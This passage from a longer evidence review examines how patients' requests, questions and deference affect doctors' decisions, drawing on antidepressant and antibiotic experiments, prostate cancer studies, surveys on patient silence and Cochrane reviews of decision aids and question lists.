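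These figures give rough estimates of *r* and *b*, the chance that challenging right advice spoils it. The estimates treat any antidepressant for adjustment disorder as a mistake. They also assume that no request made a doctor abandon adequate care for depression or withhold an antidepressant they would otherwise have prescribed for adjustment disorder. Of every 100 cases of major depression, 44 would have received inadequate care without a request, and a general request rescued 42 of them, so *r* is about 95%. Of every 100 cases of adjustment disorder, 90 would have gone without an antidepressant, and a general request spoiled 29 of them, so *b* is about 32%. The request for Paxil rescued fewer patients (*r* = 77%) and spoiled more cases (*b* = 50%).

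Such requests therefore do more good than harm only if enough of the patients making them have major depression. Suppose every patient in a group has either major depression or adjustment disorder, and all of them make the general request. Compared with saying nothing, an extra 42 in every 100 patients with major depression would get acceptable care, and an extra 29 in every 100 with adjustment disorder would get a drug they may not need. If these outcomes matter equally, the requests help on balance when more than 41% of the group have major depression. If everyone asks for Paxil instead, the threshold rises to 57%. Both thresholds should probably be lower, because untreated depression is probably worse than an unnecessary course of antidepressants.

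The request could help one woman and harm the other because it pushed doctors towards treatment in both cases. This corrected doctors who saw major depression, because they were doing too little, but doctors who saw adjustment disorder were mostly doing the right thing already. The actors used the same words for both conditions, so the request could not help a doctor tell the two women apart. A real patient's request might, because someone who has felt low for a month may be more likely to ask for help than someone who has slept badly since a divorce. But an advertisement that persuades both to ask would remove that difference.

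Asking for medication also affected diagnosis. NIH reports that doctors recorded a mental-health diagnosis for 88% of actors portraying major depression who asked for medication, compared with 65% of those who didn't. For adjustment disorder, the figures were 50% and 18%. Some of these doctors had presumably overlooked the low mood until the actor mentioned medication. Others may have recorded a diagnosis to justify a prescription they had already decided on, and the figures don't show how many doctors did each.

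### Raising a concern or demanding a remedy

In the trial, asking for medicine in general worked better than asking for Paxil on every measure of care. A patient who makes a general request raises a possible problem and lets the doctor decide what to do about it, while one who names a brand asks the doctor to approve or reject one solution. Similarly, Tomás can tell his urologist that his heart is failing and ask whether that changes the plan, or he can say he wants monitoring.

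The evidence for this difference is weaker than the percentages suggest, because each combination of illness and request had only about 50 visits. The gap between 98% and 90% acceptable care is about four visits. For adjustment disorder, the gap between 39% and 55% is about eight visits and could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in prescribing for major depression, 76% against 53%. The general request was also a request for medicine, and no actor simply asked, "Could I be depressed?"

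California Healthline's *Prescriptions More Likely When Patients Mention Specific Drugs From Advertisements, Study Finds* reports Kravitz's view that patients with either condition received the best care when they mentioned antidepressants without naming one. The results support him for major depression. For adjustment disorder, however, the actors who asked for nothing were the least likely to get an unnecessary drug, followed by those who made the general request and then those who asked for Paxil.

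If a challenge leads to a proper review, the doctor should reconsider the illness as well as the prescription. Some doctors seem to have done so. Of the actors with major depression who made a general request, 98% received acceptable care but only 76% received an antidepressant, so at least 22% got a referral or an early follow-up instead. Among those who asked for Paxil, the figure was at least 37%.

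UCSF's *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (2006) describes a later analysis of the same visits, which looked at what doctors asked. Doctors asked an average of 6.7 questions about depression when actors portrayed major depression and 5.2 when they portrayed adjustment disorder. Doctors who spent longer on these questions were more likely to diagnose depression and provide acceptable care, though this may be because doctors who already suspected depression asked more. The researchers found no evidence that requests kept doctors from taking a full history or treating the sore wrist or back. This eases one worry about requests, which Currie and colleagues illustrate with a doctor who prescribes the antidepressant a patient asks for and misses an underactive thyroid.

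Other doctors clearly yield to patients. CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing* describes an experiment in which doctors read about an invented patient who had either high or low expectations of receiving antibiotics. Doctors who read about high expectations were more willing to prescribe, even though both groups put the chance of a bacterial infection at around 40%. Outside experiments, doctors who doubted that a requested drug would work still prescribed it more than 70% of the time, according to research by Mintzes and others that Currie and colleagues cite.

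This complicates the encouraging result from China. If doctors prescribe more antibiotics to patients who seem to want them, some of the doctors who prescribed fewer to the informed students may also have been deferring to the patient. The students happened to be right, so doctors would have made the same decision whether they deferred or reviewed the case carefully. The 2014 audit suggests that deference isn't the main explanation, because it points to financial incentives rather than patient demand, but the results might differ in a hospital that profits less from drugs.

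Requests for named painkillers have a smaller and stranger effect. McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) showed 192 primary-care doctors videos of actors playing patients and asked what they would prescribe. In one video, a patient had the symptoms of sciatica, a nerve pain that runs from the back down the leg. Half the doctors saw the patient describe taking a spouse's leftover oxycodone, a strong and addictive opioid, and being amazed at how well it worked. The other half saw the patient ask for help with the pain without naming a drug.

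*Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017) found that naming oxycodone raised the share of doctors who would prescribe it from 1% to 20%. But the share who would prescribe any narcotic rose only from 55% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The request mostly changed which drug the patient got. McKinlay and colleagues found that doctors replaced weak narcotics with strong ones. In another video, patients who asked for Celebrex, a brand-name anti-inflammatory, became much less likely to get an older drug of the same general kind.

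Naming oxycodone also made doctors more suspicious. Among those who heard the request, 21% listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of those who did not. Yet the suspicious doctors were just as likely as the others to prescribe oxycodone or another narcotic. In interviews, most of the doctors who had considered drug-seeking said that the patient seemed truthful, and some planned to prescribe a few tablets while they waited for tests. The patient had also given them relevant information by saying that a single tablet of someone else's oxycodone relieved the pain. However, the doctors were paid $200 to watch a video, and they may have been more willing to prescribe oxycodone in the study than they would be with a real patient.

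Kravitz and Halpern think doctors give way to patients' requests most readily when no clear guideline applies and when they are short of time. They suggest teaching patients to ask questions such as "How many people with my problem are helped by this medication?" A doctor can't answer that just by writing a prescription, and the answer gives the patient some idea of how strong the doctor's reasons are. Kravitz and Halpern add that patients have a duty not to press for treatment they don't need, because doing so can harm other people. Unnecessary antibiotics breed resistance, and a run on a scarce drug can leave none for the patients who need it most.

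### Beyond a first visit with a stranger

The actors had no history, followed a script and never took the pills, so nobody can say whether the women who were prescribed antidepressants would have felt better three months later, or whether any of the students would have suffered without antibiotics. The experiments measure each decision against a standard the researchers set in advance. No single standard would work for early prostate cancer, where Tomás and Marcus should choose differently. The actors were also an unusual group of patients, since all those in the depression trial were middle-aged white women and all those in China were students.

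Only 53% to 61% of the doctors approached for the American visits agreed to take part, and those who refused may respond to patients differently. The depression trial ended in 2004 and the antibiotic experiments in 2009, and changes since then in guidelines, hospital finances or patients' habits could have altered the size of every effect.

Studying only first visits may also miss some of the harms and benefits of challenging a doctor. A student who annoys a doctor never has to go back, but Tomás may see his urologist for years. But a doctor who knows a patient can also judge a request better. Doctors in the painkiller study were told to imagine an established patient, and about a quarter of those who considered whether the patient was drug-seeking, but didn't settle on that explanation, said knowing the patient mattered. The doctor who has treated Tomás's heart for years would know that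 he doesn't usually refuse treatment.

The Chinese hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues used real patients, who could be offended, ignore the advice or come back the following week. Using the chatbot before a visit cut the chance of receiving any prescription by 27 percentage points, an estimate that applies only to patients who chose to use it. The students' question reduced antibiotic prescriptions by a similar 25 points, but the chatbot affected all kinds of drugs. The reduction came mainly from doctors who had described themselves as open to patients' input, while those who stressed their own authority hardly changed their prescribing.

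Like the students, the patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied. They also reported less smooth communication and said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. The doctors also found patients who had used AI less compliant, but easier to talk to, clearer about their symptoms and better informed. The survey samples were small, and the hospital's records show no material change in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but Chen and colleagues caution that this may reflect when people choose to seek care rather than better health.

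These patients did not follow a script, so nobody knows exactly what they told their doctors or whether they mentioned the chatbot. In *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, Burtch (2026) registered an experiment that controls what the patient says. It takes place in online consultations, where a computer program can play the standardised patient. Each doctor receives an opening message that includes a diagnosis from an AI system, a diagnosis from a friend of a friend, or no diagnosis. A generative AI system then plays the patient for the rest of the conversation.

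Burtch and three co-investigators planned to include between 288 and 960 doctors and to finish in February 2026. They will compare each doctor's diagnosis and recommendations with the correct ones, and record how long the doctor takes to reply and any hesitation. Comparing responses to a diagnosis from AI with responses to one from a friend should show whether doctors react to AI in particular or to any diagnosis a patient brings. The registry entry, from January 2026, lists no results. If the researchers gave some doctors a correct AI diagnosis and others a mistaken one, the results could show how often patients who quote a chatbot prevent a doctor's mistake and how often they cause one.

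## Experiments and surveys on deference to doctors

The actors in the field experiments questioned their doctors because researchers had told them to. A real patient has to notice that the advice looks wrong, trust that judgement over the doctor's, and say something. *Deference* means following advice against one's own prior judgement or preference because of who gives it. A patient who notices wrong advice but defers lowers *h*, the chance of challenging wrong advice, as much as one who never notices it.

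*The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people defer to a doctor even when one option is obviously best for their health. In an online questionnaire, 102 volunteers made imaginary medical decisions of this kind. The doctor recommended the best option in some versions, recommended against it in others, and made no recommendation in the rest. The recommendations changed what people chose, and bad ones led some people away from the better option, which they would otherwise have picked.

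The volunteers had all the relevant facts, which patients almost never have. A patient who gets a surprising recommendation may assume, often correctly, that the doctor has seen something in the scan or the notes. The volunteers may have made the same assumption when they answered the questionnaire, where it misled them.

### Advice against a patient's own preference

Patients have less reason to defer when the choice depends on which side effect they would mind more, because a doctor cannot know that better than they do. German researchers offered 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis a choice between two imaginary drugs. After each patient stated a preference, the researchers presented a clinician's recommendation for the other. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis followed the recommendation.

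In both groups, the patients who followed the advice were less satisfied with their decision than those who kept their first choice. Following the advice may have meant giving up something they wanted. But each patient decided whether to switch, so those who were unsure from the start may have been both easier to persuade and less happy with whatever they chose.

Models of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient reach a decision together, usually tell doctors to hold back their recommendation until the patient has formed a preference. The worry is that patients who hear the recommendation first will never work out what they want. *Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late* (Hamann, Kissling and Mendel, 2016) tested this on 208 hospital patients with schizophrenia. They chose between two imaginary drugs that worked equally well but had different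 side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth. Some patients received no recommendation, while others read that their own physician recommended drug A, either along with the description of the drugs or after making a first choice.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation before any choice | Recommendation after a first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| Finally chose drug A | 42% | 51% | 71% |

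The late recommendation had the larger effect, contrary to what the researchers expected. Of the 47 patients who had first chosen drug B, 27 switched. The early recommendation raised the share choosing drug A by only nine percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Hamann and colleagues could only guess at the reason. A recommendation may carry more authority after the patient has had a say, or patients may give most weight to what they heard last. Patients may also have inferred that their first answer was wrong, since the experimenter gave them contrary advice and then asked again. Nearly a quarter of these patients had been admitted involuntarily, and those patients may have been especially reluctant to contradict a doctor.

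The experiment has weaknesses that are reasons to hesitate before changing practice. The researchers wanted drug A to be unpopular, so that recommending it would go against most patients' wishes. They had tried out the descriptions on 15 patients, but in the experiment 42% of the patients who got no advice chose drug A. Nobody knows which patients in the early group received advice they disagreed with. The researchers also assigned patients by dealing forms from a shuffled pile, which is not strict randomisation.

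The researchers had also fixed the recommendation in advance, so it took no account of what the patient had just said. A urologist who asks Tomás what he wants can use his answer. If the urologist recommends radiation regardless of the answer, asking may not have protected Tomás at all.

A doctor's recommendation can still sway patients who are told that the choice is theirs. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* (Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues, 2020) asked 201 people, nearly all students, to imagine a torn knee ligament. Surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well for most people with this injury. A doctor in a video explained both treatments, said the decision should rest on the patient's preference, and then recommended one of them. On a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy), the average preference afterwards was 3.5 among those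 who were recommended surgery and 5.6 among those who were recommended physiotherapy. The two groups had not differed beforehand. About 30% of participants named the recommendation as the most important reason for their choice.

A milder statement from a doctor has a smaller effect. *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues, 2021) reports a Dutch experiment with 684 people, half of them patients. Participants watched a video of an actor playing a doctor who described two treatments. In some versions, he added that he had had very good experiences with one of them. This moved the average preference towards that treatment by 0.6 points on an 11-point scale. Most participants (88%) thought a doctor's preference would influence them at least somewhat, and 81% said they would welcome it. The amount of influence they expected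 did not predict which treatment they preferred, so people may be poor judges of how much a doctor has swayed them.

### What happened to men with prostate cancer

Tomás's decision is one of the few that researchers have followed in real clinics. The journal article *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* followed 257 men with early prostate cancer at four American veterans' hospitals. Scherr (2017) also describes this work in *Empowering Patients as Decision Makers*. Before the men saw a urologist, they said which treatment they were leaning toward, how anxious the cancer made them, and how much sex mattered to them. Surgery can leave a man impotent or incontinent, so the last answer ought to affect the choice.

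The men's treatment mainly followed their urologist's recommendation. That recommendation followed medical facts, such as the cancer's severity, rather than what the men had said they cared about. Most of the urologists were still in specialist training, and more experienced ones might have asked more questions.

Deference is only part of the explanation. If a urologist never learns that a man dreads impotence, or learns it and recommends the same treatment anyway, the man's preference can affect the decision only if he rejects the recommendation. Scherr found that the men were rather passive. In about a fifth of the appointments, the patient or a companion asked the urologist for a recommendation, sometimes with the words "What would you do?"

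The severity of a cancer should affect its treatment, though, and some of the men's first preferences may have rested on misunderstandings that the urologist then cleared up. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* describes a later study in which the doctor's recommendation again predicted treatment and the patients' preferences did not. These patients were mostly satisfied and felt little conflict about their decision, which may mean their doctors took their preferences into account. But treatment for early prostate cancer is a credence good, meaning that patients can't easily judge its quality even afterward, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that they chose well.

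Recommendations also predict whether men have the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. *The influence of physician recommendation on prostate-specific antigen screening* used survey data in which men recalled what their doctors had told them. Among those who had heard about both the benefits and the risks, 56% had the test if the doctor recommended it and 21% if the doctor did not. Some of that gap may exist because doctors recommended the test more often to men at higher risk, or because men who had the test were more likely to remember a recommendation.

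Some patients seem to accept a recommendation more readily when they know what lies behind it, unlike the patients in Xiang's economic model, who resist it more. University of Utah Health's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016) describes research on surgeons who told men with prostate cancer that surgeons tend to favour surgery. More of the men who heard this chose surgery, although two other treatments were equally effective. Perhaps the admission made the surgeon seem honest. Patients might react differently to a surgeon who disclosed the fee, since a financial interest is not quite the same as a bias towards one's own specialty.

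### When the doctor's judgement is better

Patients have their own biases, which a doctor's recommendation can correct. One is *omission bias*, the tendency to accept a larger risk from doing nothing over a smaller risk from acting, as when someone refuses a vaccine that is less dangerous than the disease. *A matter of perspective* (Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people are more willing to act on someone else's behalf. Participants imagined themselves as a patient, a doctor treating one patient, a medical director writing guidelines, or a parent. They chose differently for others than for themselves.

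Ubel and colleagues (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, asked American primary-care doctors to consider two treatments for a fatal illness. One gave a better chance of survival but could cause unpleasant side effects. They randomly assigned each doctor either to choose as if they were the patient or to recommend a treatment to a patient.

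| Scenario | Doctors | Chose the treatment with more deaths for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 242 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Avian influenza | 698 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

According to Sleep Review's *Making a Recommendation Changes How Doctors Think About Medical Choices*, the researchers avoided cases like those the doctors saw in practice, so that habit and past experience would not determine their answers. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that doctors who make a recommendation can set aside emotions that would mislead them, but that this does not make every recommendation objective.

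Whether the recommendations were better than the doctors' own choices depends on why the two differed. If the doctors recoiled from a vivid side effect when they imagined suffering it themselves, advising someone else may have helped them see the odds clearly. But some may sincerely have thought the side effects worse than the added risk of death, and the recommendation would be a bad one for a patient who feels the same way. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, a patient who asks only "What would you do?" or only "What do you recommend?" may not realise that the other question could get a different answer.

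Two hypothetical cases show when a patient should defer to a doctor. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the doctor is right 90% of the time, the patient is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the doctor will be right in 18 of those, so the patient should defer despite having good judgement. Now suppose the question is which of two side effects the patient would find harder to live with, and the patient is right 95% of the time and the doctor 60%. They will disagree in 41 cases out of 100, and the patient will be right in 38 of those.

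A doctor who recommends a treatment is usually answering both kinds of question at once. Tomás should normally defer to the urologist's forecast of what the tumour will do, but not to the urologist's view of how much that matters compared with the side effects. He can separate the two by asking what is likely to happen with each option before asking which one the urologist would pick.

Patients can also be wrong about what they want. In the experiment by Pieterse and colleagues, people who had just watched a doctor describe two treatments scored a median of 11% on recalling the pros and cons, and 16% reported no preference. A preference formed in five minutes from a half-remembered video may not last a week, or may rest on a false belief. If a man wants surgery because he thinks any untreated cancer will soon kill him, his urologist needs to correct him, and if he then changes his mind, he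 has learned something. Experiments that count every change of preference as deference will include such cases. Decision aids, which set out the options and help people work out what matters to them, are meant to help patients form better-founded preferences before the doctor gives an opinion.

Even patients who are right to defer must choose which doctor to defer to, and they may choose badly. *The Effect of Physicians' Treatment Recommendations on Their Epistemic Authority* (2015) describes an experiment in which 631 people read about someone visiting a surgeon, an orthopaedist or a dentist. In different versions, the doctor advised against treatment, suggested waiting, or recommended a minor, moderate or major procedure. Readers rated the doctors who recommended a procedure as more expert. The researchers measured ratings, not decisions, but if patients follow the doctors they rate more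 highly, they will follow advice to treat more readily than advice to wait. Tomás might then trust the urologist over the heart doctor partly because the urologist wants to do something.

### Why patients keep quiet

Patients who disagree with a doctor often have social reasons for hiding it. Frosch, May and colleagues (2012), in *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult' among key obstacles*, held six focus groups with 48 people around San Francisco. The participants wanted to share in decisions but felt they had to act like good patients and feared being labeled "difficult". Some described their doctors as authoritarian. According to Fierce Healthcare's *To avoid 'difficult' label, patients take passive role in care decisions*, they worried that challenging a doctor would lead to worse care or damage the relationship. Most were white, well educated and well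 off, so a lack of education or confidence is unlikely to explain their silence.

In *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, Adams, Elwyn and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,340 people over 40 about an imaginary decision on treating heart disease. Nearly all said they would ask questions (93%) and discuss their preferences (94%), but only 14% said they would voice disagreement if the doctor's recommendation conflicted with those preferences. Most (79%) felt able to disagree but doubted that it was socially acceptable or would do any good.

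Among those who would not disagree, 47% feared seeming difficult, 40% thought disagreeing would harm their relationship with the doctor, and 52% worried that it might stop them getting the care they wanted. Age, race, education and income made no difference. The researchers counted people as willing to disagree only if they averaged at least 5 on a seven-point scale, so some of the other 86% may have been undecided.

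These fears have some basis, since the doctors in the Chinese antibiotic experiment were less polite to the informed students.

The earlier example of 1,000 decisions, with an advisor who is right 90% of the time, gives a rough estimate of the effect of silence. Suppose patients who doubt a recommendation say so only 14% of the time, whether or not the advice is right. Challenges then fall from 240 to about 34. If the advisor reviews challenged advice carefully, the net gain falls from about 32 decisions to between four and five. If the advisor always yields, the net loss falls from 150 decisions to 21. Silence therefore hurts patients most when their doctors would have reconsidered, and it protects them when their doctors would simply have given in.

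Patients who won't openly disagree may still ask a question, and doing so changed some of the prescriptions in China. But patients who say on a survey that they would ask may not do so at the appointment. *So Let's Go On Like This?* describes routine consultations for multiple sclerosis in which clinicians asked what bothered the patient most and then moved quickly to advice. Patients agreed rather passively and generally did not ask about other options. Many had stable disease, so carrying on as before may have suited them.

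In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked people what they had withheld from their doctors. They surveyed 2,011 American adults through a website for small paid tasks and 2,499 people aged 50 or over through a separate online panel.

| Had ever avoided telling a clinician that they... | Adults, average age 36 | Adults, average age 61 |
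|---|---|---|
| disagreed with a recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| did not understand instructions | 32% | 24% |
| did not take a prescription as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| took a certain medication | 15% | 10% |

Neither sample represents the whole country, and a single occasion many years ago was enough for someone to count as having withheld information. In AJMC's *Most Patients Have Held Back the Truth From Doctors, JAMA Results Show*, Elstein warned that asking whether people had "ever" done this could exaggerate the problem. People gave not wanting to seem a difficult patient as a reason for withholding information 51% of the time in the younger sample and 38% in the older one. Many also did not want to take up more of the clinician's time.

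People in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something from their doctors, although they probably had the most to tell. Elstein suggested letting patients disclose this information through an impersonal questionnaire. A chatbot might also make disclosure less embarrassing, though people could still defer to its advice.

Patients who stay silent don't always follow the advice. Some of those who hid how they took a prescription had presumably decided at home not to follow the doctor's instructions. This can be worse than an open refusal, because the doctor still believes the patient is taking the drug and may prescribe a higher dose when it seems not to work.

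## Randomised trials of decision aids and question lists

Some patients keep quiet because they don't know enough to have a question. Even a bold man won't ask why his urologist didn't mention monitoring if he has never heard of it. *Decision aids* are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and their odds, and patients often study them before they see the doctor.

### A decision aid about statins

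NICE's *Should I take a statin?* (2023) shows how such an aid works. NICE is the public body that writes treatment guidance for England's health service. The aid is for people who have never had heart disease or a stroke and are considering a statin, a daily tablet that lowers cholesterol. A doctor, pharmacist or nurse first estimates the reader's risk of either illness over the next ten years, and the reader turns to the diagram for the nearest score. For a risk of 20%, the diagram shows what happens on average if 100 such people take a statin for ten years:

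- About 80 stay free of heart disease and stroke, and would have done so without the statin.
- About 7 stay free because they take it.
- About 13 get heart disease or have a stroke anyway.

Researchers call such counts of people *natural frequencies*. An advertisement could truthfully claim that the statin cuts the risk by about a third, since it prevents 7 of the 20 expected illnesses. The counts also show that 93 of the 100 people take it every day for ten years without it preventing either illness for them. Among people with a risk of 8%, the statin helps about 3 in 100, and among those with a risk of 40%, it helps about 15 in 100.

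The aid presents side effects the same way. Out of 100 people on a statin, about 28 get muscle pain, but 26 of them would have had it without the drug. A reader who saw only the first number might think the drug is 14 times as likely to cause muscle pain as it is.

In the short part about values, readers are told that the choice is theirs, then asked whether they feel sure, know the benefits and risks, know which of these matter most to them, and have enough support to decide. Other aids include a longer exercise in which patients rate, rank or trade off the features of each option. In one method, adaptive conjoint analysis, patients choose between pairs of imaginary treatments, such as a stronger drug with more nausea and a weaker one with less, and their choices are used to estimate how much each feature matters to them. Tomás might discover that he would accept a higher chance of the cancer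 spreading to avoid ending up like his friend.

### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed decision aids since 2003. The latest edition of its review, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues' *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

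| Outcome | Average effect of an aid | 95% interval | Trials (people) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0–100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Choice fits informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed (0–100) | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 (12,104) | High |
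| Conflict from unclear values (0–100) | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 (11,880) | High |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 (4,348) | High |
| Regret | No clear difference (1.2 points lower) | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 (3,707) | High |
| Visit length, aid used beforehand | No clear difference (3.0 minutes shorter) | 7.8 shorter to 1.9 longer | 5 (420) | – |
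| Visit length, aid used during the visit | 1.5 minutes longer | 0.8 to 2.2 longer | 8 (2,702) | – |

These are good results for a leaflet or a video. Patients learn more, judge the odds better and leave fewer decisions to the doctor, and the consultation takes at most a minute or two longer. The gains in knowledge are the most secure finding, because they were measured by tests with right answers. The results on how patients felt are less secure, because patients can usually tell whether they have been given an aid, and someone who has just worked through one may feel obliged to say they are well informed. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues could not tell from most of the reports how the researchers had dealt with this problem, and they rated 34 of the trials at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

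The absence of extra regret is only mildly reassuring. Treatment is often a credence good, meaning that patients can't judge its quality even after receiving it, so they may feel little regret about even a poor choice.

Some aids also made little difference, which an average over 209 trials does not show. In Yilmaz, Egorova and colleagues' *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice* (2026), six hospitals introduced a website for patients deciding whether to have, or replace, a device that shocks the heart out of dangerous rhythms. All six started with ordinary care and added the website on different dates, in random order. The 96 patients who joined after the website was introduced felt no more involved in the decision than the 54 who joined before. Their conflict scores were slightly lower (a median of 12.5 against 16.4), but the difference could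 be due to chance. Scores below 25 count as no conflict, so most patients had little room to improve. They had more room to improve in knowledge, but the share who answered at least two of four factual questions correctly rose only from 54% to 60%, which could also be due to chance.

### What people chose, and how they fared

Knowing more sometimes leads people to choose differently. The previous edition of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues' *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2017), pooled 105 trials and found three shifts:

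- 14% fewer people chose major elective surgery over more conservative treatment. This result was borderline until the reviewers removed a trial of preventive mastectomy, after which the reduction was 16% (interval 3% to 27%).
- 12% fewer people chose the PSA blood test for prostate cancer (interval 2% to 20%).
- 65% more people chose to start a new diabetes medicine, but this figure comes from only four small trials and the true increase could be anywhere from 6% to 156%.

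For most other tests and screening programmes, the aids made no clear difference to what people chose. A newer review, *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), found that aids improved people's knowledge but did not significantly change how many went for screening.

The direction of the change therefore depends on the decision, unlike the effect of the actors' requests for antidepressants. Decision aids seem to have moved people away from operations and towards diabetes medicines. This may be because patients had been overestimating the benefits of the operations and underestimating those of the medicines, or because the people who wrote the aids leaned in those directions.

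Health outcomes could help to settle this, but there is little evidence on them. The 2017 edition found no apparent difference in general health or in the condition being treated. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, points out that no trial had yet measured what researchers call preference-linked outcomes. For example, such a trial would ask men before treatment how much they feared impotence, then check years later whether those who feared it most had been more likely to avoid it. Jordan also finds too little evidence on whether people stick with the option they chose.

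### Choices that fit the patient's values

Without health outcomes to go by, researchers judge a decision by whether the patient understood the options and chose the one that suited their values. This standard has the advantage that Tomás and Marcus can both meet it while choosing differently, but it is hard to measure. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 earlier reviews of the subject and found no two identical definitions of the same concept.

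A widely used measure of informed choice, published by Marteau and colleagues in 2001, scores three things as yes or no: whether the person knows enough, whether they view the test or treatment positively, and whether they go ahead with it. Under this measure, a choice is informed if the person knows enough and either accepts something they view positively or declines something they view negatively.

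Whether a trial counts a choice as informed depends heavily on the cutoffs researchers set. *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, the plan for a trial of a breast-screening aid, requires at least 8 correct answers out of 13 for adequate knowledge. It measures attitude with six questions scored from 1 to 5 and counts a total of 24 or more as positive. A woman who scores 23 has averaged 3.8 out of 5, so she leans towards screening, but the trial will class her attitude as negative. If she has adequate knowledge, the trial will record a choice against her values if she intends to be screened and an informed choice if she doesn't.

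*Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a trial for people with multiple sclerosis, sets the pass mark for knowledge at the score that the top 30% of patients reach at the start, so about 70% begin the trial uninformed by definition. The Danish study *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening* avoids this problem by reporting knowledge and attitude as separate scores with no pass mark.

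A larger problem is that an aid can improve a combined measure of knowledge and fit without improving anyone's choice. Suppose 70 people in every 100 choose in line with their attitude, with or without an aid. If 40% of those 70 pass the knowledge test without the aid, 28 people have made an informed choice. If 70% pass with it, 49 have. That is 1.75 times as many, the same ratio as in the 2024 review, but nobody has chosen differently. Some of the 21 trials behind that figure may have used a different kind of measure, but the ratio alone cannot show how many people ended up with a treatment that suited them better.

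*Clarifying Values* (2021) gives a cleaner estimate, though only for values exercises, not whole aids. It pooled randomised trials of these exercises and found a real but modest benefit, a drop of 4 percentage points (interval 2 to 6) in the share of choices that went against the person's values.

People's choices can also match their attitudes because they go along with whatever a clinic offers. *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* surveyed 275 women, of whom 217 had a positive attitude to the test and only two a negative one. In all, 188 women acted in line with their attitude, and 186 of them had a positive attitude and took the test. A woman who had never thought about it would probably have matched too. The study left out the 56 women with neutral attitudes and reported that 31 of the remaining 219 (14.2%) had made an informed choice.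 That is also the number of women who acted against their attitude, so the researchers may have mixed up the two groups.

Sprosen and colleagues report a related criticism, that the measure ignores whether people deliberated. A patient who adopts the urologist's preference before filling in the questionnaire will usually give answers that match the treatment choice, so deference can be scored as an informed choice.

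Asking people how they feel about a decision can't replace checking whether it matches their values. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) found that the exercise with pairs of imaginary treatments brought patients' choices closer to their values, but the patients felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted.

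Even a perfect match leaves some bad advice undetected. Tomás could learn the average odds for men with early prostate cancer, pass the test, and choose radiation because he wants to live as long as possible. But his heart failure means those odds don't apply to him. The statin aid includes a warning to consider age and overall health as well as the risk score, but it can't work out their combined effect for each reader. So the measure works best for catching misjudged values, and only if researchers report the match separately from the knowledge score.

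*Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* found that only 13 of 86 trials measured the match. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a plain-language summary of the 2024 review, reports only moderate confidence in the result because so few trials measured it.

### Lists of questions

A decision aid covers one decision and goes out of date as the evidence changes. A *question prompt list* is a simpler alternative that suggests what to ask and leaves the current facts to the doctor. Some lists are long. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (2025) describes one with 14 questions for women who have had breast cancer surgery and another with 50 questions. It rates only six of the 16 articles it covers as having a low risk of bias.

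Cancer patients who receive a list of questions to ask their doctor generally ask more. The Italian guidelines *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients* summarise an earlier review of 15 randomised trials and one other study, in which patients with a list asked significantly more questions in four of the six trials that counted them. Two trials found less anxiety a few weeks later, and two found more straight after the appointment, though the increase faded within a week. In two of the four studies that tested memory, patients remembered more of what they heard when the doctor had endorsed the list. Endorsement may matter because many patients fear seeming difficult, and a doctor who hands them a list gives them permission to ask.

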